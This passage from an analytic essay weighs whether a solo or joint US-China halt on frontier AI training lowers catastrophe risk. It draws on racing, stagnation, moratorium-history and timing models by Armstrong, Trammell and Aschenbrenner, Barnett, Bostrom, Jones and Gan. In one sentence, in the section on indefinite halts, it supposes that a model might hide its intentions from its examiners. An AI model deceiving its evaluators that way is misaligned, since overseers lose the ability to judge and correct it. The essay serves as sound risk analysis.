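A joint halt also stops the strongest rival, so the remaining danger comes from third countries and hidden projects. According to Epoch AI, the United States and China together acquired over 80 percent of new AI computing power since 2022, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Suppose such a developer has a 5 percent chance of overtaking during the two years, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 10 percentage points higher because nobody outside could inspect it. The added risk is then 0.5 percentage points, a third of the added risk from a solo halt.

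| Illustrative values | Solo halt | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | China and all other foreign developers | Third countries and hidden projects |
| Extra chance that a rival overtakes | 30% | 5% |
| Extra danger if it does | 5 points | 10 points |
| Added risk | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |

The figure for the joint halt depends on verification. If China cheated undetected, the calculation would be similar to the one for the solo halt, but with two years instead of one. Inspectors would shorten T to the time they need to catch the cheating. If they need three months, a rival six months behind would again have to move at twice the American pace to catch up.

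The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025 shows what this would involve. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and require owners to register any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need to run continuously for about two years to reach the training cap. A cheat could still link many small clusters or find algorithms that need less computation, so the draft also restricts some research. The treaty is much stricter than the joint halt, which sets its limit at the best existing models.

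AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that holds back superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary by the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, *AI 2040* gives that path a probability of 3 to 15 percent and an all-out race 25 to 50 percent. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. That would be worth doing even for someone who opposes a halt today, because without those measures a country could only halt alone.

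### Racing as a danger in itself

The calculation so far treats the danger of each developer's model as fixed. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how competition changes it. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A higher level slows a team down, but the level equals the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.

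When every team knows the others' abilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, D, and the enmity between teams, e. D is measured on a scale where dropping every precaution is worth 1. Enmity runs from 0, when teams do not mind a rival winning safely, to 1, when they consider it as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e). The second team therefore does better by cutting safety if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D ÷ e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to do this is D ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller.

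Suppose the lead, D, is 0.3 and enmity, e, is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a solo halt halves the lead, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent, even though neither team has become more reckless by nature. If a treaty instead preserves the lead and lowers enmity to 0.3, safety reaches 1 and the risk falls to zero. The risk is highest when the teams are tied, because neither can then take any precautions without falling behind.

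This model supports the case for a treaty, because hostility makes the race dangerous whoever is ahead, and openly pursuing an American lead probably increases hostility. It also supports the worry about a solo halt, because using up the lead leaves less room for caution afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams that know more about each other's abilities can take greater risks, so a treaty may work better if inspectors confirm that training has stopped than if each side reveals how good its models are.

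The model's probabilities are not forecasts, and it omits relevant factors such as a company's reputation and the chance that governments step in. Its teams are also equally concerned about disaster, whereas the claim about less careful developers is that some are less concerned than others.

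## Estimating the risk of stagnation and of a halt that never ends

Even a halt that every country respects can do harm if it lasts too long. Critics who worry about this argue that economic growth will stall unless AI takes over much of the research, and that a world stuck at its present level of technology stays exposed to the dangers of that technology until one of them strikes.

### Why growth might stall

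Economists often treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher yields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that in the United States, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The economy's productivity was therefore growing at little more than half its earlier rate. Single fields show the same pattern. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity in crop yields has fallen by about 5 percent a year. According to the blog Nintil, a later study that used the same method outside the United States also found a decline.

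Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they accept that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. By this measure, an economy that added the same number of dollars per person every year would be running short of ideas. Their results therefore point to slower growth, not an end to progress.

Growth has held up as well as it has because the number of researchers kept rising, and that may not continue. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that each doubling of the technology level takes about four times as much research effort as the one before. He also cites a projection that the world's population will peak soon after 2050 and fall substantially by 2100. Once the population stops growing, research effort can rise only if a larger share of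 people do research. Raising that share from 1 percent of the workforce to 16 percent (invented figures) would allow two more doublings, and a third would require 64 percent.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if the population shrinks at a steady rate. In the simplest version of the model, income per person levels off at

present income × (1 + βg ÷ η)^(1/β),

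where g is the present growth rate, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If g and η are both 1 percent and β is 3, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues found, income levels off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times its present level. Other plausible values give up to 1.9 times. The slowdown is very gradual, and technology takes between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to its final level.

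Stronger AI might prevent stagnation by doing the research itself. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the supply of human research labour limits the pace of progress, and that AI could remove this limit. A halt would delay the full effect. But the models that produced this year's proofs and code have already begun to ease the limit, and people would keep using them during a halt.

### How a stall becomes dangerous

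Slow growth is not a catastrophe in itself, but MacAskill worries that a society might stall after it has learned to engineer pathogens and before it can reliably stop them. The danger would then be a state risk, and even a small yearly probability would add up to a large cumulative one if the stall lasted long enough. The table uses Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 0.034 percent a year, as a constant rate.

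| Length of the stall | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.07% |
| 100 years | 3.3% |
| 1,000 years | 29% |
| 10,000 years | 97% |

MacAskill thinks a stall could last for centuries or longer, so he counts it among the main threats to humanity's future. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticises his argument for resting on the idea that stagnation is inevitable. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects that the word "stagnation" makes any society without economic growth sound like a failure. That objection has some force here, because the table depends on the yearly danger, not income. A country could stop getting richer and still become safer every year by installing air filters and screening DNA orders.

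Past stalls were also regional, and other societies carried on. Historians disagree about when science slowed in the medieval Islamic world, but by the eighteenth century European presses were printing about a billion books while Ottoman presses printed some 50,000. A stall as long as those in the lower rows of the table would require every society to stop and not restart.

### The growth models

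In 2020 the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which even a short stagnation could do lasting damage to humanity's prospects. He summed up the argument as "it is stagnation that is risky", according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model and explained more fully when the conclusion holds.

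Their first version leaves out policy. The yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, which rises through each level once. Each level adds its yearly danger multiplied by the years spent there to a total, X, and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Suppose, with invented figures, that technology passes through three stages of 50 years, with yearly dangers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent, and is perfectly safe afterwards. X is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. If technology moves twice as fast, X halves and the chance rises to 88 percent, even though the most dangerous stage arrives sooner. If technology stops for good in the middle stage, X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

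Faster growth helps in this version only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Nothing in the first version shows that the danger will fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a policymaker who can give up some consumption to reduce it. While people are poor, the policymaker accepts risky technologies as they arrive, because extra consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up. Later, people consume so much that losing some matters little to them, and they have a more valuable future to protect. The yearly danger therefore rises and then falls, a shape that economists call a Kuznets curve.

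Survival then depends on two conditions. A society that spends all its extra output on safety must get safer, and the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how quickly it falls with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. In the model, civilisation can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. They use 1.5, a central estimate from the economic literature.

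In a simulation where the danger is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation skips ten years of exposure to the danger.

By the same arithmetic, if the joint halt froze all technology for two years, it would add two years of risk at about 0.1 percent a year and lower the chance of survival by about 0.13 percentage points. But the halt would stop only one line of work. If that work supplied a tenth of the progress that matters for safety during those years (an invented share), the loss would be about 0.013 points.

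### When faster growth does not help

The simulation treats all danger as state risk, but losing control of a stronger model, the danger a halt is meant to prevent, is mostly a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for this by making yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level but multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ, so it multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0, total risk halves. If ζ is 1, it stays the same, as it would if each new technology carried a fixed chance of disaster no matter when people developed it. If ζ is 2, it doubles, as it might if people need time to learn from one model before they can safely build the next.

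With a good policymaker in the model, faster growth looks better again. It lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), where β now measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β to 2 and γ to 1.5, which makes the limit 5. The limit is this high partly because they assume that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model is not a thorough study of this kind of risk. They also point out that if danger comes only from new steps, stopping completely is the safest course, because the later steps never happen. So for loss of control, the model can support a permanent halt without giving a clear answer about a slower pace.

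They themselves give an example in which speed is fatal. Suppose that safety improves with time, however fast technology moves, so that the danger from a given level of technology falls in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly danger falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)^1.5, which adds up to a finite total. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the yearly danger falls only as 1 ÷ (1 + t)^0.5, the total has no limit, and nobody survives. Much of the dispute about AI is over which case applies. People who think alignment research needs stronger models to study expect safety to keep up with capability, while people who think it mostly needs time fear the second case.

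The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 model in *High risk, low reward*. According to a summary of the paper, the model tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, so richer societies would have no strong reason to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new version meets this objection because it ties danger to the level of technology. But it still assumes a policymaker who weighs safety against consumption correctly, and they cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of that.

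In the 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner also found that averting a catastrophe may be impossible if the returns to research diminish rapidly and larger economies are much more dangerous. This complicates using the paper against a halt, because the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is a reason both to fear stagnation and to doubt that growth leads to safety.

In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high. That is a strong argument against stopping technological development in general.

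### A halt to one technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern speeding up or slowing down all technologies together. They accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger more than changing the speed of everything. A halt to frontier training is similarly selective, since biologists, engineers and builders of narrow AI would go on working with the help of today's models. A defender of the halt can therefore accept the whole model and still say that its case against slowing down applies to a general slowdown, not to a selective halt.

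This reply weakens as the halt gets longer. If general AI models come to do most research, stopping them for fifty years would slow nearly everything, and the halt would begin to resemble the stagnation in the model.

A government that saw growth fading could also lift the halt decades before the danger became large, because on Jones's figures a stall takes about a century to get halfway. The trap Jones describes, in which a society that waits too long to adopt the best policy can no longer escape decline, concerns birth rates and closes only after the population has been shrinking for a long time. A two-year halt that began now would end before the population's projected peak.

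Finally, faster research brings dangerous inventions sooner as well as protective ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concedes that faster growth raises the danger in each year until safety catches up, and its case for faster growth is that there would be fewer dangerous years overall. It suggests that, other things being equal, safety deserves more weight than speeding up growth. Critics of a halt reply that the dangerous inventions will come anyway. That is plausible for engineered pathogens, which existing tools already help people design. But when the invention is an AI model that a halt is meant to prevent, this reply is only right if the model would be built regardless, which is the point in dispute.

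### How a short halt could become a long one

All of this changes if nobody lifts the halt. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 percent. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett thought governments might write such a ban into law, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything. They might also keep extending a temporary measure. Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension grew into a phase-out of nuclear power. Two things would make extending an AI halt likely. Developers might have to prove safety before restarting, and Barnett doubted they could do so within decades, since a model might hide its intentions from its examiners. The jump in capability after a halt also grows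 with the halt's length, so each year officials would have a better reason to wait another.

A halt based on the rule, which can end only when somebody quantifies the danger, is especially likely to be extended.

Scott Alexander, writing about the same debate, put the chance that without AI people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years at more than 50 percent, against about 20 percent for AI destroying the world. He expected engineered pathogens to be the most likely cause, followed by some mixture of stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. The first figure is broader than the second because it includes poverty and bad government as well as destruction. Alexander did not take these figures as an argument against short, carefully designed pauses. At a constant yearly risk, 50 percent over a century comes to about 1.4 percent over two years,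 but he expected these dangers to take generations to become critical, so the risk during the joint halt would be much smaller.

### What enforcement would take

A long halt is also harder to enforce than a short one, because training gets cheaper. Barnett cited an estimate that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and on the image-recognition trend mentioned earlier, better algorithms halve the computing needed about every nine months. If both trends continued during a halt, a training run that initially cost $1 billion would cost about $90 million after two years and about $6,000 after ten. Inspectors can find a billion-dollar data centre, but to enforce a ban on $6,000 training runs they would have to check ordinary offices and homes.

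Governments could slow both trends by restricting chip factories and research. But researchers share algorithms freely, and Barnett thought stopping them would take global monitoring and policing of what people now regard as free speech. He quoted a scene by Bostrom in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the recordings for forbidden work. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe. Barnett added that the harm might outlast the halt, since voters in eastern Germany still differ from those in the west decades after communist rule ended.

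Alexander thought this fear was misplaced. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change, and he expected public support for a ban to vanish once it threatened people's laptops. A participant in the debate similarly argued that states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, a halt that becomes too burdensome to enforce will usually collapse.

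A halt that collapses carries dangers, including a sudden jump in capability, but it can't also be permanent. The more likely a long halt is to collapse, the less likely it is to last for centuries under a world police state, so an estimate of the risks of a halt should not count both risks in full.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that stayed

Barnett listed several earlier moratoria on both sides of the question. The table gives what became of them.

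| Moratorium | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned all tests except underground ones |
| Experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975 and resumed |
| Human cloning, many countries | Still in force |
| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Planned for three months, but the last reactors closed for good in 2023 |
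| Some genetic health tests sold to the public, United States, 2013 | The regulator began to allow them again in 2015 |
| Funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, United States, 2014 | Lifted in 2017 with a new review process, though the government imposed another pause in 2025 |

The DNA moratorium ended quickly because scientists wanted to continue and could agree on what would make the work safe. The lasting ones either banned something few people missed, such as cloning, or left a substitute. Armies could still test bombs underground, and Germany could burn coal. A halt to AI would resemble both groups. Companies and their customers would press hard to end it, as in the DNA case, but nobody has agreed on what would make the next model safe, and existing models are a good substitute. Since Barnett picked the examples to illustrate an argument, the share of them that lasted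 is weak evidence of how likely a given halt is to last.

None of these moratoria needed the surveillance he described. Test explosions and reactors are hard to hide, and a scientist who clones a person has little to gain. AI training that cost a few thousand dollars would be easier to hide and offer more to gain.

### A figure for the joint halt

The joint halt ends after two years unless both governments renew it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that they keep renewing it for a century. Ord's estimate for an engineered pandemic over that time is 1 in 30, and suppose that stronger AI would have removed half of it. The added risk is then

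0.05 × 0.5 × 1/30 ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.08 percentage points. The 5 percent and the half are both invented. One half is more reasonable here than it was for a two-year delay, since stronger AI would have a century in which to produce defences, though narrow systems would supply some of them anyway.

A 5 percent chance that the halt lasts a century adds about 0.08 points. That is about twelve times the 0.007 points that the joint halt adds by delaying pandemic defences for two years, and about a sixth of the 0.5 points from a third country or hidden project taking the lead. The estimate is sensitive to the 5 percent. If Barnett's 10 to 50 percent applied to a halt of a century, the result would be between 0.17 and 0.83 points. A much longer halt could add more risk even if it were less likely, since a 1 percent chance that the halt lasts a thousand years would add about 0.13 points.

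The calculation leaves out the risk of tyranny. If one century-long halt in twenty led to a permanent police state (another invented figure), the added risk would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points, three times the pandemic figure. Stronger AI could also help a dictator stay in power, so part of that danger exists without a halt. The calculation also leaves out the AI catastrophes that would be prevented during a century without stronger models. Even if the risk of AI catastrophe is 2 percent, the lowest figure in the range Soares gave, a 5 percent chance of such a century would remove 0.1 points of risk, slightly more than the pandemics would add.

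The agreement's drafters can change the 5 percent more easily than the other numbers. Requiring both governments to approve each renewal gives either one the power to end the halt. Requiring a published reason each time, and a list of tests that would justify restarting, would make it harder to renew the halt out of habit. The German suspension also had an end date, but it had no such tests, and the government that set the date could also replace it.

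## Combining the estimates in a model

The risks that a halt adds are now all expressed as percentage-point increases in the probability of catastrophe, so a decision-maker can add them to find how much AI risk the halt must remove to offset them. Simple addition is accurate enough because the probabilities are small.

### What each halt has to achieve

| Source of added risk (percentage points) | Joint halt | Solo halt |
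|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences arrive later | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governments keep renewing the halt for a century | 0.08 | Not estimated |
| Total | 0.59 | 1.50 |

A halt lowers the overall danger only if it reduces AI risk by more than the total in the last row, which is about 0.6 points for the joint halt and 1.5 for the solo halt. Most of each total comes from losing the lead. If every country with enough chips joined the joint halt, its total would fall to about 0.09 points, or 0.12 if stronger AI would have removed half of the pandemic danger instead of a tenth.

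The joint total leaves out the risk that a century-long halt leads to tyranny (0.25 points on the earlier invented figures) and the AI catastrophes the halt would prevent. If the AI risk is 10 percent, preventing those catastrophes is worth 0.5 points, so on these figures including both effects would shift the total slightly in favour of halting.

How much AI risk a halt removes depends mainly on safety research. Suppose the risk from stronger AI is 10 percent, and each year of research before anyone trains it removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The joint halt then removes 1.9 percentage points of AI risk and lowers the total risk by 1.3 points. The solo halt removes 1 point of AI risk but raises the total risk by 0.5 points.

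The next table shows the net change in danger when one input at a time is divided or multiplied by ten. A minus sign means the halt makes a catastrophe less likely. For the solo halt, ten times the chance of being overtaken would exceed 100 percent, so the table uses 100 percent.

| Input | Joint halt, input ÷ 10 | Joint halt, input × 10 | Solo halt, input ÷ 10 | Solo halt, input × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
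| Yearly chance of an engineered pandemic | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Share of that danger stronger AI would soon remove | −1.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chance that the halt lasts a century | −1.4 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Chance that a less careful developer overtakes | −1.8 | +3.2 | −0.8 | +4.0 |
| Yearly progress of safety research | +0.4 | −9.4 | +1.4 | −8.5 |

A tenfold error in the pandemic estimate doesn't change the sign of the result for either halt, but an error about rivals or safety research can change it for both. The solo figures are slightly too favorable to the solo halt because they assume that a rival who overtakes will use what American researchers learned. If the rival ignores it, the research helps only in the 70 percent of cases where the Americans stay ahead, and the solo halt has to remove about 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

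The size of the AI risk matters less than the dispute about it suggests, because the danger from a rival's model should scale with the danger from AI models in general. The solo estimate assumed that a rival's model would be 1.5 times as dangerous as an American one, 15 percent against 10. If the American figure is really 2 percent, the rival's should be about 3, and the halt adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points. A solo halt therefore has to remove about 15 percent of the AI risk, whatever its size, to offset the risk it adds, and research that removes 10 percent a year is not enough. The joint halt has to remove about 5 percent of the AI risk plus 0.09 points. Two years of research would remove 19 percent, which is enough if the AI risk is above about 0.6 percent. People who put the AI risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 20 percent can therefore agree about both halts if they agree about rivals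 and research.

### When waiting stops paying

Several published models treat the same comparison as a question of timing. Damon Binder's, from 2021, is the simplest. Bostrom describes it as trading background state risk against the step risk of building superintelligence. Let λ be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and let a(t) be the chance that a superintelligence built after t years would be safe. If a safe one ends all other dangers, the chance of a good outcome is

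e^(−λt) × a(t).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate λ and raises the second at the proportional growth rate of a. The best time to build is when these two rates are equal.

Suppose that the risk of an unsafe system, x = 1 − a, falls at a steady rate r. Then a grows at the proportional rate r × x ÷ (1 − x), which equals λ when

x = λ ÷ (λ + r).

If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from building falls by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), humanity should build when that risk reaches about 0.94 percent. Falling to that level from 10 percent takes about 22 years.

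The formula can include a rival as another background danger. A solo halt adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk for a year's delay, so λ is 1.5 percent and x is 12.5 percent. An AI risk of 10 percent is below that threshold, so the solo halt should not begin, which agrees with the sum above.

In this model humanity always builds superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is, because a constant background danger would destroy a civilisation that waited for ever. That conclusion fails if other measures can lower the background danger, as vaccines, air filters and treaties can. The model also has a single decision-maker. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction by enemies would build once the AI risk fell to about 8.7 percent, nine times the threshold that is best for humanity. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could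 then make matters worse by leading such a government to build now instead of waiting.

### People alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper asks what would be best for people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could hold death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching when

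(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x up to about 97 percent. Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal illness.

The 97 percent limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. The limit would be 33 percent if success added only 20 years of life, and about 2.4 percent if it added one year. The comparison is also with never launching, so it applies to a permanent ban and not to a halt of a year or two.

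For delays, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best waiting time is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the present death rate (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after success (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, that happens whenever the risk is below about 19 percent. At 20 percent the best wait is eight months, and at 50 percent it is a little over nine years.

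Apart from a small correction for deaths after the launch, this is Binder's rule with a different background danger. Binder counts only events that end humanity, while Bostrom counts each person's own death, which is far more likely in any given year. The table applies both rules to a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Danger that waiting prolongs | Yearly rate | Launch when the AI risk reaches | Wait |
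|---|---|---|---|
| Death of each person now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| End of humanity from other causes (illustrative) | 0.1% | 0.94% | 29 years |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic (Ord) | 0.034% | 0.32% | 39 years |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still differ by decades about when to build it. A two-year halt is too long in the first row and much too short in the others.

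For people now alive, being slightly wrong does little harm. At a starting risk of 20 percent, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an expected 1,120 years of life for an immediate launch and 1,118 for a launch after two years. Whether the delay helps again depends mainly on progress in safety research. The figure for a two-year delay would be 1,267 years if safety improved by 50 percent a year and 1,067 if it did not improve at all.

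Other assumptions change the best wait but don't make it very long. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent annually, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after success is twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Giving each additional year of life less value than the one before brings the wait back up to about 1.1 years.

### A pause late in development

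Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes that the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that.

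On these assumptions, the best pause at that point is usually short. For a starting risk of 20 percent, it ranges from zero to 1.3 years across eight scenarios. If developers can also influence the earlier stage, going through it faster is often best. Bostrom describes this combination of a faster approach and a brief pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because he assumed that the fast phases of research end at those points. Assuming longer phases, or none, would give a different pause. It is also hard to tell how close developers are to AGI. Bostrom's reasoning could lead someone who expects AGI within a year to support a halt now, and someone who expects it in 2040 to oppose one.

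Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is a reason to tie the end of the two example halts to test results instead of a date.

Readers who commented on the paper objected mostly to its values. One pointed out that besides years of healthy life, people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a real surgery patient can express those wishes. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he endorses the paper's standpoint only as one component of a more plausible view. He also thinks concern for ageing parents, which favours haste, may roughly balance concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting.

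Another weakness is that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, though he calculates how one would change the best waiting time. He accepts that if ordinary research were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI.

### Future generations

Counting people who do not yet exist changes the result. Bostrom's own 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of that future. Removing one percentage point of existential risk saves a hundredth of it, so it is worth a delay of ten million years.

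By this calculation, the benefits postponed by a two-year halt matter very little compared with the halt's effect on the risk of catastrophe. But the risk that the halt never ends matters more than the postponement, because a permanent loss of humanity's prospects is also an existential catastrophe.

The ten-million-year figure also depends on humanity surviving long enough to use that time. If the danger from engineered pandemics stayed at Ord's 0.034 percent a year forever, humanity could expect to last about 3,000 years. Cutting risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 30 years, which is still far longer than either example halt.

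### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and asks how many years people should run it. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. At first, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's, while the gain is 10 percent more growth. In this model, people should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

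How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio falls to five, and they should never start.

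In a second version of the model, AI can also extend life, and the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because a death avoided directly offsets a death risked. With γ at 2 and no medical gains, the limit on acceptable risk is 4.9 percent, which falls inside the 2 to 20 percent range that Soares attributed to the more optimistic experts. Those experts therefore can't use the model to decide whether to go ahead until they settle what AI will do for medicine.

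Jones also finds that, without medical gains, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, in the limit to zero. If AI halves death rates, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This need not contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, because Jones's planner must adopt the AI now or never, whereas Bostrom's can wait. Jones says it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. He also warns that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

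*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds the missing option, a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The AI produces 30 percent growth while it runs. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps its value for a long time and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. In the best case it adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future. When it isn't worthwhile, it slightly lowers that value because the growth arrives later. People for whom extra consumption soon loses its value gain least from pausing, presumably because they would run the AI only briefly anyway.

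Houlden also calculated the best length of pause when the risk falls steadily during it. A 13-year pause, for example, would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the program behind these results had mistakenly returned a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. The corrected program finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed, so the table understates the case for pausing.

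### A pause during a fast takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) presents the newest and most detailed model of a pause, using numbers from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task 18 months later. In the model, the chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75 percent, half from state risk and half from step risk.

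In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the models in use at that stage are still fairly safe. The lab's computing power quadruples during the pause, so when development resumes, the lab spends less time at the most dangerous levels, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. This reduction hardly changes with the starting date, but the hazard added by waiting rises as models get stronger, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 makes catastrophe more likely.

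This turns the sudden jump in capability after a halt, usually a reason not to halt, into a benefit, because Gan assumes that each step carries the same danger however fast a lab takes it. Gan acknowledges that if hurrying made each step more dangerous (ζ above 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), the catch-up could add risk instead. A slowdown also does worse than a pause when research achieves nothing. Holding capability research to about 8 percent of the lab's computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones.

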